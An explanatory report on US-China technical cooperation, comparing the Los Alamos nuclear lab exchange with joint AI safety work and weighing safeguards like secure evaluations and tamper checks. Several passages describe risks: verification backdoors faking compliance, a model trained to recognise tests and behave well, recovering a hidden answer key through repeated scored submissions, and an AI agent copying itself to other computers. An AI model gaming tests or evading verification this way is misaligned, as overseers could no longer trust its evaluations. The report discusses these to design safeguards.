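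That March The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. Prosecutors charged Lee with moving large amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer, but not with giving it to China. They still persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology. The newspaper later admitted its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, though he calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

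A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah gave the director of central intelligence a more careful assessment. It found that China had obtained classified information on American warheads by espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its later weapons work. The panel thought Chinese scientists had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than copied American ones. It also thought the laboratories' scientific contacts could be valuable for safety and for preventing the spread of weapons, and recommended a separate study of them.

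The formal exchange is also an unlikely source of the W88 leak because the informant appeared in 1995, before the first workshop. Hecker has reason to defend a programme he championed and a laboratory he ran, but this timing does not depend on his judgement. Something could in principle have leaked during earlier visits.

After the report, American officials discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the laboratories for several years. Hu told Hecker that the report had hurt Chinese scientists too, because many people in China believed that their celebrated weapons designers had relied on stolen work. When Hecker tried to revive the exchange, a Chinese general demanded a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both countries. The Bush administration was willing to call it legal but not beneficial.

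Civilian work did recover, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020. According to NTI (2026), a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear threats, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, but experts from both countries still met near Beijing that July. Hecker does not know how much of the improvement in civilian security reached China's weapons complex.

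### Applying four risks to AI safety work

Bucknall and colleagues would consider, before any joint AI project, whether it could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They applied these tests to four kinds of safety work.

| Joint work | Advances AI everywhere? | Helps a rival catch up? | Exposes other secrets? | Allows deliberate harm? |
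|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely if they only confirm known facts | Often avoidable | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | Yes, through a backdoor that fakes compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Very little | Avoidable | Not directly, but countries may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Possibly, but perhaps only slightly | Possibly | Yes, if it builds on sensitive national systems | Yes, through misuse or backdoors |
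| Evaluations | Mostly indirectly | Yes, if partners share ways to draw out abilities | Depends on the subject | Little for question sets, more for joint testing |

They judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification is easier because it can confirm a claim without revealing anything new. Finding out which data a company used to train its model could reveal valuable methods, but checking its claim that it used a particular dataset both sides already know about should reveal much less.

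The Open Skies Treaty works on a similar principle. It lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but limits what the observers can learn by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

Some verification work could reveal sensitive information. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification, could uncover properties that even the developer did not know about. A mechanism built into a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and inspectors who count processors in a data centre may also see its security systems. The case for sharing verification work is therefore stronger for software that checks a narrow claim than for hardware, where American export controls are strictest. Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposed devices would not depend on the AI chip's design, which could reduce the need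 for detailed knowledge of the chip.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a definition of an AI incident or a list of steps for assessing a dangerous model. They mostly record what both sides already know. A shared definition of an incident would make the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 more useful. Governments could even agree on general standards for protecting model weights while each company kept its own defences secret. But American intelligence agencies would find it harder to spy on Chinese companies with better security, so they might object to a standard that safety researchers considered harmless.

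Infrastructure includes shared software and computing power. Any tool that makes safety experiments easier may make other AI research easier too, although plenty of similar tools already exist. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a shared system would make it easier to notice a rival's progress. That is plausible for a jointly run computing centre, where each partner could see what the other was running, but the argument does not apply to software that a partner can copy and use at home.

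Evaluations are riskier when partners share elicitation methods, because these methods can also improve a model's performance outside tests. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include the phrase in their models' standing instructions. A dangerous-capability test can also give a developer a target. Partners can avoid many of these risks by testing for less sensitive faults, such as false or biased answers. They could also work on general problems, such as how to tell whether a model has already seen the test questions in training.

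These judgements rest on the reasoning of experts in AI and policy, not on experiments. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure what a partner learned from any joint project or compare the benefits of the four areas. Researchers could test part of the argument by giving one team the results of a joint safety project and another team only published papers, then comparing how much each improved a model. This would provide some evidence on the two capability columns of the table.

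The framework also leaves out political risk. None of its four dangers explains why the nuclear laboratory exchange ended. Congress and the press were reacting to suspected spying that had come to light before the joint projects began. A low-risk AI project could end the same way if someone accused a participant's employer of theft.

### Starting with less technical topics

RAND is more cautious and suggests that avoiding technical cooperation altogether may be safer. It prefers topics such as risk management, incident reporting, "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and how to run a safety institute. These discussions could still encourage riskier use, but they are less likely to reveal the most sensitive technical details.

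RAND also thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting. All three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote, in January 2025, required some form of it. American officials had discussed such reporting but did not know how best to design it. An exchange that offers the United States useful Chinese experience would be easier to defend in Washington than one in which knowledge flows mainly to China.

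The two recommendations agree on protocols and differ mainly over verification. RAND's approach would keep more secrets, but some promises would be impossible to check. If both governments promised not to train models above a certain size, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Working on verification may therefore be worth the technical risk for an agreement that depends on it, but not for a general statement of principles.

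In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, including Ding, looked instead for concerns that the two countries already share. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or policy it discussed. They then rated the overlap between the American and Chinese documents as strong, moderate or weak.

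The overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. It was strong for transparency to users, which an American government framework describes as a basis for accountability. A Chinese safety standard likewise requires developers to disclose some information about their models. The documents also overlapped on the reliability of AI systems and on involving different groups in decisions about AI.

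These ratings depend on the judgement of two researchers, who classified each area of overlap and discussed disagreements until they agreed. The team did not formally measure their consistency. The collection had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. It also relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that American interests in areas such as technical standards have changed less than the language.

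A topic can be risky to discuss in detail even when both countries worry about it. Both governments fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, for instance, but neither would want to explain the weaknesses in its own networks. Transparency to users looks more promising because the two countries agree on much of it and can discuss it without revealing how to build a better model.

A Chinese think tank linked to state security has proposed developing shared terms for AI risks without sharing model weights. Leaving out weights would sacrifice little, since American companies would not offer those of their best closed models anyway. Shared terms could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If one government warned of a "loss of control", the other would need to know whether that meant a crashed program or an AI agent copying itself to other computers.

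The nuclear exchange suggests that talks limited to safe topics may involve the wrong people. Officials who discuss incident forms may have little influence over the engineers who train the most advanced AI models. RAND argues that early contact still builds relationships for later cooperation. Hecker had the same hope when he accepted the narrow nuclear programme, but it ended before it could grow. His experience supports starting early, but it also shows that a few years of good relations can give little protection.

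### Where safeguards fail

Open publication is the simplest safeguard. Neither partner can later accuse the other of obtaining published work secretly, and outsiders can check it for hidden flaws. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find such flaws. The US government set a good precedent in 1997, when it invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new standard cipher and to attack one another's designs. A Belgian design won, and banks around the world still rely on it.

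Openness worked less well for Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The US National Security Agency promoted it, and the American standards agency adopted it in 2006. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that whoever had chosen certain numbers in the design might be able to predict its output. The standards agency did not drop the method until 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened suspicions of a deliberate backdoor. Chinese engineers can cite the case as a reason to distrust American partners.

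Publication is unsuitable for the answers to dangerous-capability tests because it cannot be undone. It also does not control private conversations. A researcher answering a question about a published paper may explain an unpublished method.

Working in a third country avoids American visa rules, and a neutral host can also supply tools. The international network of AI safety institutes, which did not include China, used testing software from Britain and Singapore in a trial exercise.

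American export and sanctions rules and Chinese limits on travel still apply when a meeting moves to another country, and the host country's intelligence service may listen in too. After the Cox Report, changing which American institutions took part helped more than changing the location. Chinese weapons scientists stopped dealing with the American weapons laboratories but kept meeting American academics.

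Partners can also share test results without revealing the test or the model to each other. In a secure evaluation, one side loads its questions into a sealed computing environment and the other loads its model. The computer runs the test and releases only an agreed score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials suggesting that this arrangement can keep the test data private.

The score may still mislead, because a developer could submit a safer model than the one it plans to release, or train its model to recognise the test and behave well. Whoever controls the computer might also find a way to read what is inside the sealed environment. If the partners skip that environment and only report their scores to each other, each has to trust that the other's scores are accurate.

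Repeated results can leak information too. Suppose two countries share 200 yes-or-no questions but keep the answers secret, and a developer can submit answers as often as it likes and see its total score. The developer can work out the whole answer key in at most 201 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls. The partners could limit the number of attempts or report only a pass or fail, but then they would learn less about the developer's model.

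Tamper checks guard against a partner altering a shared tool. For software, each side can compute a fingerprint of its copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Matching fingerprints show that both sides have the same program, but not that it is safe, because a partner could have hidden a backdoor in it before the first fingerprint was computed.

Hardware needs physical checks. Suppose a country supplies ten identical monitors for its data centres, and foreign inspectors pick one at random to install and another to take apart. The country's best chance of cheating comes from rigging five, which gives a 28 per cent chance that the inspectors install a rigged monitor and dismantle a clean one. If they dismantle five monitors instead of one, that chance is at most 10 per cent, however many the country rigs.

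This assumes that the inspectors would recognise a rigged monitor when they opened it. A flaw in the common design would be in all ten monitors, and the inspectors might mistake it for a normal part. A spy agency that found the flaw might also keep quiet to exploit it.

A sound technical check still needs governments willing to keep using it. To address fears of hidden sensors, the Open Skies Treaty lets a country inspect a foreign observation aircraft before it takes off, or supply its own aircraft for the flight. The United States still left the treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over parts of its territory, and Russia left the following year.
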